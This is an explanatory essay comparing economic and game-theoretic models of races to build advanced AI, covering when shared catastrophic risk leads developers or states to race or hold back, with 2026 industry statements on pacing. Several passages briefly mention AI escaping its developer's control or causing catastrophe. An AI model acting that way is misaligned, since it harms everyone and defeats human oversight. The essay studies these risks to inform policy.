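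In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, the outcome also depends on how hostile the states are. If they are only moderately adversarial, or the one that is behind is not very capable, shared risk leads the lagging state to hold off using the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

### When a small lead decides the race

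In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. This makes haste unusually valuable, because a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. In the version published in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues make their advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, test one such model by adding luck. Two states race, and the one that performs better is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on m, the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose performance is 0.1 better wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 55 percent at m = 2.

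Safety can rise considerably when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, µ = 1, and enmity is 1, so each regards defeat as no better than disaster. If the better performance always wins, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, as in the original model. Luck matters more as m falls, and the safety level rises to 0.69 at m = 5 and to complete safety at m = 2. Each state still wants its own system to work, and at m = 2 rushing improves its odds of winning too little to justify the risk.

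The finding that knowledge is dangerous holds only in part. The race never becomes safer when each side learns only its own capability, but it can when each also learns its rival's. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, the benefit of finding that one side is far ahead outweighs the danger of finding that the two are close.

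A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted the effect of knowledge for a different reason. Teams in the model pick a safety level once, while a real laboratory might spend far more on safety if its leaders came to believe their next system could be catastrophic. Neither model includes that possibility.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the race for the atomic bomb. American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Once the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States hid its results, spent heavily on the project and put less effort into safety. The timing fits their account, but the war was spreading in the same years, so rising enmity would explain the change just as well.

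In another version of the race, the loser's tests are dangerous too. If both states' safety counts equally and neither knows any capability, the formula's safety level falls by half at an enmity of 1 and by a quarter at 0.5. A state's precautions then do less to protect its own prize, and part of their benefit goes to its rival.

In Polborn's model, every player develops its own product and competes with it for the prize. Each decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Beyond some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe that hits everyone, so the overall risk depends on the loosest player. Any more restrained player can loosen to that level and improve its odds of winning without adding danger. So all players end up equally loose, even if they value the prize differently, and the level depends on the player who values it most.

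In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If r is the prize divided by the loss, B/a, and there are N players, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + r/N) / ((N − 1)·α·r)].

The parameter α has the same role as m. With two players, one that is 10 percent looser than its rival wins 57 percent of the time when α = 3 and 95 percent of the time when α = 30. Polborn plots the case where the loss is ten times the prize, and the other rows of the table apply his formula to a smaller and a larger loss.

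| Loss-to-prize ratio a/B | Two players, α = 3 | Five players, α = 3 | Two players, α = 30 | Five players, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 29% | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 7% | 4% | 42% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 7% | 5% |

In the middle row, two players competing for a prize worth a tenth of what they could lose accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe when a small lead is decisive. Each expects to lose almost four times the prize. A developer with no competitor would take no risk. Polborn shows that, however small the prize, everyone drops all restraint once α is high enough.

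The table also shows that the loss deters risk-taking, since the risk falls a great deal in every column as the loss grows. The model supports the claim that a decisive enough race can outweigh a shared loss, which is weaker than the claim that developers ignore the loss.

In Polborn's model, the race is most dangerous with two players and becomes safer as more join, provided the prize is worth no more than the loss. This is the opposite of the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team with many rivals seldom wins there, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can trigger the catastrophe whether or not it wins, so the danger to itself does not shrink as the field grows. Its gain from recklessness does shrink, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four rivals than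 one.

Polborn's model also always has an equilibrium in which every player drops all restraint, however large the loss from a catastrophe. A player that held back alone would lower its own odds of winning and leave the risk unchanged. Polborn expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium instead, which they would do if they moved in turn and could see each other's choices.

### A loss that cancels out

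In all of these models except Polborn's reckless equilibrium, a developer can reduce the danger by taking more care. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a moment when that is no longer possible. Two sides are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the only decision left is whether to deploy now or let the other side do it.

Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays an investment I. With probability p the system is safe and the leader gets the prize B. Otherwise both sides suffer the same loss, a. Tan assumes that p rises with the time spent on safety research, but compares the two choices at a single moment, with the same p for both. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

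leader: pB − (1 − p)a − I

follower: −(1 − p)a

The leader does better than the follower by pB − I. Both payoffs include the expected loss, (1 − p)a, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

With I = 1, p = 0.8 and a = 20, each side's expected loss is 4, whichever side deploys. Deploying beats letting the rival deploy once 0.8B is more than 1, so the race threshold is a prize of 1/0.8 = 1.25. For the leader to gain from deploying at all, the prize also has to cover its expected loss, so the break-even threshold is (1 + 4)/0.8 = 6.25. For the two sides together to gain, the prize has to cover both sides' expected losses, so the joint threshold is (1 + 8)/0.8 = 11.25. The table repeats the calculation for a loss of 100.

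| Threshold | Prize needed if a = 20 | Prize needed if a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Race: deploying beats letting the rival deploy | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even: the leader gains by deploying | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| Joint: the two sides together gain | 11.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between the race threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region". If B = 5 and a = 20, the leader expects −1 and the follower expects −4. Both would be better off at 0, with nobody deploying, but a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy goes first because −1 is better than −4. With a = 100, the payoffs are −17 and −20, and the developer still goes first because doing so is still better by 3.

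Tan also claims to prove that the region grows with the loss, but the proof has a sign error. It measures the region as the race threshold minus the break-even threshold and gives the derivative a positive sign, but that difference is negative and falls as the loss grows, from −5 to −25 in the example. The claim holds for the break-even threshold minus the race threshold, which rises from 5 to 25. Developers deploy at 1.25 in both columns, so a wider region does not mean earlier deployment. A larger loss only adds to the cases in which going first is a bad bet.

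The cancellation is exact because the follower loses as much as the leader. If a rival's disaster costs a developer only h, the race threshold becomes [I + (1 − p)(a − h)]/p. With a = 20 and h = 10 it is 3.75, and with h = 0, the developer-only case, it rises to 6.25, the same as the break-even threshold. Tan uses this to explain why nuclear deterrence worked and why a race to AGI would lack the same restraint. In a nuclear standoff, the side that holds its fire survives as long as the threat of retaliation is credible, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In an AGI race, waiting does not protect a developer from a rival's disaster.

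*Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the argument without equations and describes shared ruin as a fixed condition of the game. It also says that states race because they consider defeat worse than shared ruin. The catastrophe can drop out of a developer's decision without that fear. In Tan's payoffs, losing to a safe AGI is far better than a catastrophe, but developers still go first because they expect the catastrophe to be equally likely whether or not they do.

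Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster severe enough to alarm everyone but not to end the race, would not by itself slow developers down. If it only raised their estimate of a, the race threshold would not change. But an accident would probably also lower their estimate of p. If that estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the race threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, because developers would think the prize less likely. That is still well below the prize of 22 that the leader's own gains and losses would require at a = 20.

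Sharing the prize has a stronger effect. If the follower gets a share S of a successful system, the race threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)p]. The threshold is 2.1 at a share of 20 percent and 6.25 at 40 percent, and it reaches the joint threshold of 11.25 at 44 percent. If the loss were 100, reaching the joint threshold would take a share of 49 percent. An equal split would remove the reason to go first. A penalty on the deploying side alone would also raise the race threshold, because the follower would have no matching penalty to offset it.

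As evidence, Tan cites the behaviour of the United States and China in 2024 and 2025, when both sped up while researchers warned of extinction. The cancellation effect could explain this, but governments and companies may instead have thought the warnings exaggerated, or expected a prize large enough to justify the risk. Telling these explanations apart would require estimates of B, a and p as the racers saw them. The model also assumes that if one side does not deploy, the other will. If both can wait, the loss may not cancel.

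### The saviour premium

So far both sides' systems have been equally likely to be safe. Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is safer. If it puts the chance of a safe outcome at p₁ for its own system and a lower p₂ for its rival's, its advantage from going first is

p₁B − I + a(p₁ − p₂).

The last term is the "saviour premium". Here the shared loss affects the comparison again, but now it gives the developer a reason to hurry, because going first replaces a more dangerous system with one that the developer trusts more.

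Even a small difference in trust matters if the loss is large. If p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.78, a loss of a = 20 gives a premium of 0.4 and lowers the race threshold from 1.25 to 0.75. A loss of a = 100 gives a premium of 2, twice the investment. The developer would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing to it, as it would for any loss above 50. The developers who fear a catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to race, and a warning shot that raised their estimate of the loss would speed them up.

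Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to someone else. These statements also help with recruitment and public relations, so they are weak evidence of what drives the companies.

Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at most one can be right. If they are equally dangerous and both act on this belief, they deploy at a lower prize than they would with accurate beliefs, with no gain in safety. If one really is safer and its rival was about to deploy, the safer one going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 22 to 20 percent in the example. If the rival was not about to deploy, going first creates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe where there was none.

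## The view that a shared catastrophe makes developers hold back

Like Tan, Fudenberg and Koh assume shared risk, but they find that two firms interested only in their own profits may still slow down if the danger is high enough, even without a regulator forcing them to. Their paper addresses a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

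### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it after seeing how far the other has got. A firm's capability is its total progress so far.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, also moves forward at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing capabilities stay dangerous until the threshold reaches them.

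Racing raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. (This α is unrelated to the one in Polborn's model.) Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more over time if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

The hazard, λ, is the chance of a disaster per unit of time. It can rise as the leader gets further past the threshold, but it is constant in the simplest case. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.01 means about a 1 percent chance of disaster each year.

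### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both keep to it, moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and they face no danger. For each dollar a firm now earns in a year, its future profits are worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like an extra discount rate because a firm may not survive to collect. Their profits are then worth

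1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Racing is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms would give up by slowing down together.

With g = 0.5, α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and r = 0.05, racing together raises each firm's profits by about 4 percent a year, while keeping to the threshold raises them by 2 percent. The two are equally valuable to a firm at a hazard of 0.02. The last column of the table uses the full equilibrium conditions, which involve more than this comparison.

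| Hazard λ | Value of racing forever | Value of keeping to the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 33 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 25 | 33 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.05 | 17 | 33 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.07 | 12.5 | 33 | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 0.05 per year, two racing firms have a 63 percent chance of a disaster within 20 years. Racing is still an equilibrium, even though each firm would be worth twice as much if both slowed down.

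### Why racing survives at a hazard that both firms would rather avoid

Below the first cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), pacing breaks down because a firm that races from a level start can never fall behind. Whatever its rival does, it faces the same hazard as if both raced and earns at least as much profit. At a hazard of 0.01, it can guarantee itself 50, so it won't accept 33.

The second cutoff depends on what a firm can gain by slowing down against a rival that always races. If the two are level, it gains nothing, since the rival will pass the threshold anyway. A firm that is ahead can stay at the threshold and delay the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits. The rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not it slows down, so β drops out. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.05 in the example.

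Between the two cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, the rival is committed to racing. A leader that waits at the threshold until the rival catches up, and then races too, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss from waiting is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader would do better by waiting.

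They call the highest range "pacing only", which slightly overstates their result. Above the second cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would slow down for a while, but they don't show that the pacing strategy is the only equilibrium left.

Under that strategy, the firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader gives up its lead by letting it do so, provided the leader is not too far beyond the threshold. Once they are level, both wait for the threshold to reach them if necessary and then move with it. Firms that can remember past behaviour can reach the same result more simply in the middle range. Both keep to the threshold, and if either leaves it, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium in that range.

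### What pacing depends on

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the rate of safety progress, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.004 and 0.01, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance beyond the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for a low enough hazard, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Here, more patient firms also find pacing easier, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in a long race.

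Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Suppose two firms are level with each other and already past the threshold. At a hazard of 0.03, the formulas imply that pausing is worth it only if the threshold would reach them within about 6.4 years. At 0.05, the limit is about 12.5 years. Firms further ahead than that race forever, even though, at the same hazard, they would have kept to the threshold had they started there. The model is much less encouraging if today's systems are already far ahead of safety research.

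Even firms that cooperate may not choose a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that when r + λ is below α, which holds in the example for any hazard under 0.05, some equilibria in the middle range give both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. In these equilibria the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and each accepts some danger during the other's turn in return for a turn of its own.

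The model also assumes that both firms can see the threshold clearly and that it moves at a fixed speed, so a pause never slows safety research. Real developers disagree about how far safety research has progressed, and some of that research may need access to newer systems. If firms could hide new capabilities until they deployed them, pacing would be harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm that cheated could build a lead before its rival responded.

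All these results assume that firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted some of society's losses. The effect can be large. Suppose a disaster also cost each firm 33 years of profit at the rate it was earning when the disaster struck. Including this loss lowers the value of racing at a hazard of 0.01 from 50 to 33 and the first cutoff from 0.02 to 0.01.

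### Countries that choose once

The same question arises for states. The usual argument for a national race is that if one country doesn't build a powerful AI, a worse country will. On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sets out this argument, although its title rejects it.

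Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the shared loss, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer the same loss c, which represents misuse, loss of control or great-power war.

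The prize, B, is the difference in payoff between coming first and second. Accelerating alone adds (0.5 − x)B to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If (0.5 − x)B is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, neither wants to accelerate first.

The table works this out for B = 10 and x = 0.3, with nothing for the country that comes second.

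| Shared cost c | Both keep a normal pace | Accelerating alone | Normal pace against an accelerating rival | Both accelerate | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Both accelerate |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Both accelerate, or neither does |
| 30 | 5 | −23 | −27 | −25 | Both accelerate, or neither does |

Raising the shared loss from 3 to 30 does not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both countries accelerate. A country whose rival is accelerating suffers the loss whatever it does, so the loss cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model, and only the prize affects its choice. A large shared loss makes restraint possible here but does not guarantee it.

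For restraint to be possible, the cost c has to exceed a share 0.5 − x of the prize, so a cost of more than half the prize is always enough. But c is an average that includes the times when no disaster happens. If acceleration caused a disaster one time in ten, then at x = 0.3 restraint would be possible only if the disaster cost more than twice the value of the prize.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries compete over many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. The countries then earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If accelerating alone pays an extra sum f in each such round, and countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is an equilibrium when

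c > (0.5 − x)B + f × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average and the last factor is 9. An extra 0.2 per round then raises the required cost from 2 to 3.8, so the cost of 3 that sustained restraint in the table is no longer enough. If faster development yields less in the meantime, the condition is easier to meet. That seems unlikely for a country whose companies sell what they build, although Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents and a public backlash could slow momentum.

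All of this requires the two countries to agree about the danger. If one put the cost at 1 and the other at 3, the first would accelerate regardless, and the second, knowing this, would follow. They also need a way to check on each other, to be confident of reaching the good equilibrium and to detect cheating in a longer race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, extends a race model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

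### When a pause is worth it whatever the rival does

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a high enough loss from catastrophe would put a moratorium on superintelligence in each state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, its system causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and if it paused, its system is safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. When W = 1, C is the loss-to-prize ratio.

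Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but it helps less when the route to superintelligence is more uncertain. When this uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

The table applies their formulas to equally capable states. The first three rows use settings they plot, and the last row changes the danger of racing.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | C above which a mutual pause holds | C above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
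|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. The model of Fudenberg and Koh has the same three ranges, although the two models have little else in common.

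A state can prefer to pause even when its rival races, because it may still win, and its system would then be safe. In the first row, pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, and the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. The state therefore prefers to pause only if catastrophe is much worse for it than defeat.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing. With the settings of the first row and a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. It pauses once C passes about 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these values "subversion", since the leader's caution gives its rival an opening. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equally matched states do so only once C reaches 8.9.

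The model's assumptions about pausing favor a moratorium, because two pausing states still compete, one still wins, and the winner's system is always safe. A real moratorium might end without making superintelligence safe, or it might not end. The model also has only two players, who choose once, and leaves out states whose leaders want results before the next election, a problem that Roussel and colleagues raise.

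They think that states may be moving towards the range where a pause holds, because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, the declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence is thin, because signatures and new institutes show concern but not that a government considers a catastrophe several times worse than losing the race. The US and China also sped up during the same period. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

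### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from two assumptions used to justify racing. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous for the racers.

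War is the earliest danger. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent for good might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the conflict limited. It would hold off if it didn't understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. It would also hold off if the project stayed secret, but a project that big would be hard to hide. A state that expected to win the race itself would hold off too, but it would have to be close behind, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't help the leader either, because a rival that can steal the leader's work can keep up without attacking. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, argues that an AI race would make a crisis over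 Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A state that avoids war might still lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to improve very fast, because slower progress would let others keep up. Fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

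Only some of these risks are strictly shared. A loss of control could ruin everyone, but a strike on data centres or a coup at home harms the state that raced. These last two are more like developer-only risks, and they would deter a state from racing even where a shared loss cancelled out.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their example, which uses invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Even poor verification could provide that much confidence.

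The required confidence is low because mutual restraint is assigned a payoff of 10. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and restraint would indeed remain an equilibrium. But if the payoff were 2.1, a state would need to be 91 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it was worth holding back itself.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would not build the system. If the risks of war and of a coup raised the total danger of going ahead to 30 percent,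 it would hold back even if the chance of China building it were still 20 percent. The argument for restraint therefore holds only if racing is more dangerous than trusting the rival, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

They are optimistic about verification. Arms control often fails because inspections that would reveal cheating would also reveal military secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, so states could check on each other without revealing many secrets. In a footnote they add that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train such systems with far less computing power.

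## Whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely

Tan's model of shared risk predicts a race, while Fudenberg and Koh's allows a joint slowdown, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how a rival will act when one developer holds back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts earlier, when both countries can still choose restraint. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm keep responding to the other's progress.

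### The same payoffs with a rival that can wait

This hypothetical example keeps the earlier numbers for Tan's payoffs but lets both developers wait. The investment is 1, the system is safe 80 percent of the time, each developer loses 20 in a disaster, and whoever comes second gets no prize. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first one pays for the investment.

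As before, going first is worth 0.8B − 5 and going second is worth −4.

| Prize B | Both wait | Deploying while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival deploys | Both try to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.6 | −4 | −1.7 |

At a prize of 5 there are two equilibria, one where both developers wait and one where both deploy. If the rival waits, deploying lowers a developer's payoff from 0 to −1. If the rival deploys, waiting lowers it from −2.5 to −4.

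Tan's cancellation effect comes from comparing −1 with −4. If the rival will wait, a developer compares −1 with 0 instead, and the loss no longer cancels because waiting avoids it. One developer's restraint then lowers the chance of a disaster from 20 percent to zero. If the rival deploys, the chance stays at 20 percent and the developer who waits only gives up the prize.

The choice therefore depends on how likely a developer thinks its rival is to wait. With these numbers, a developer does better by waiting if it puts that chance above 60 percent. If each developer lost 100 instead of 20 in a disaster, a chance above 8 percent would be enough. A larger shared loss encourages restraint here, as long as the developer has some reason to think its rival might wait.

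At a prize of 7, a developer gains 0.6 by deploying while its rival waits, so it deploys even if it fully trusts the rival to wait. The rival loses 4, so the two together lose 3.4.

### What happens if the prize keeps rising

A pessimist can reply that waiting at a prize of 5 won't last if both developers know the prize will keep growing. Once the prize passes the break-even threshold of 6.25, each expects the other to deploy. A developer that waited until then would have an even chance of being first and an expected payoff of −2. If it deployed slightly earlier, at 6.2, it would be sure of going first and its expected payoff would be −0.04.

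Its rival can work this out too, and would deploy at 6.15. Each planned date gives the other side a reason to deploy just before it, until the prize is down to Tan's race threshold of 1.25. If the prize is already 5, both deploy immediately.

Economists have known about this kind of unravelling since the 1980s. Tan cites a 1985 paper by Fudenberg and Tirole among the works that established it. Fudenberg also co-wrote the more hopeful model of pacing.

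The argument depends on the prize being certain to rise. Suppose it will either jump once from 5 to 7 or stay at 5 for good. If it jumps, both developers deploy and each has an expected payoff of −1.7. Deploying now while the rival waits brings a certain loss of 1, so waiting is better if the chance of a jump is below about 59 percent. Tan mentions a related result by Weeds (2002), in which enough uncertainty makes both firms in a patent race hold off.

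It also depends on a single move deciding the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up gains its lead only gradually, and its rival can see this and respond, so moving a day early is worth very little.

Safety research on its own can make waiting unstable, even though each month of it makes deployment less dangerous. Waiting was stable with a prize of 5. If the chance of a safe outcome instead rises steadily from 0.8, deploying while the rival waits becomes worthwhile once that chance passes 0.84. Each developer expects the other to deploy at that point and so wants to deploy just before it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier date. Both therefore deploy immediately, with a 20 percent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of −2.5 each. If both had waited until the chance of a safe outcome was 0.95, each could have expected about 0.9.

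Safety progress does make waiting worthwhile when it comes in large steps between one opportunity to deploy and the next. If the chance of a safe outcome will be 0.9 at the next opportunity, each developer expects a payoff of −0.25 from waiting, which is better than −1 from deploying alone now. If the chance will be only 0.85, the expected payoff from waiting is −1.4, so they deploy now. Safety research therefore helps most when something stops either developer from deploying slightly early, such as a long training run or an agreed date that both can check.

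### Restraint when the rivals carry on

In the example, only one system is released, so a developer's restraint doesn't help if another developer takes its place. In Gan's model, each lab's system adds its own danger, so one lab's restraint removes part of the total even if its rivals don't respond.

Gan considers three labs that each spend half of their computing power on making their models more capable. The chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one lab cuts that share to 0.06 percent, the level that would suit the three labs jointly, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three did the same, it would fall to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction.

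Most of the 18-point drop in risk comes from the restrained lab's own system. Gan's formula gives a risk of about 61 percent even if the other two labs did not slow down, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 points.

Rivals don't always respond by slowing down, either. Gan finds that their response depends on how large the commercial prize is compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's own scenario, the prize is exactly three times as large, so the others don't respond to a small change. The scenario is assumed, and a different prize would change its results.

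Fudenberg and Koh give another reason why a lone pause might make a disaster less likely. The rival left in front may also stop if the hazard is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a disaster by any given date, in any equilibrium.

A rival may also slow down because it depends on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. These developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already proven. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

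If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' research computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. These rough estimates concern followers, and they don't show how Anthropic would respond to a pause at OpenAI, since neither trails far enough behind to depend on the other.

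### What developers said in 2026

Many people who work in the industry think that rivals would not match one developer's restraint under present conditions. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government, without asking for a pause, to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible.

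Two months later, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. The limits on the rate of progress depended on other companies agreeing to them, and Amodei thought that some of these limits would need government help because of legal obstacles. A developer would behave this way if it thought that joint waiting was possible but did not trust its rivals to wait unprompted.

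Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. He accepted that the change would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident in American companies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would reduce the danger from customers who misuse a system, but not from a system that escapes its developer's control before release.

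Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why he expects rivals to copy good practice. He describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". This is his own recollection, without a count or a named example, and a practice that wins recruits can be worth adopting for that reason alone. A slower training schedule might also win recruits, but it risks losing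 the lead. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

### What developers changed

Developers have matched each other most clearly on outside scrutiny. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form" of them. This change in conduct followed a rival's example, but allowing evaluators doesn't by itself slow a developer down, so it is weak evidence that a rival would give up speed.

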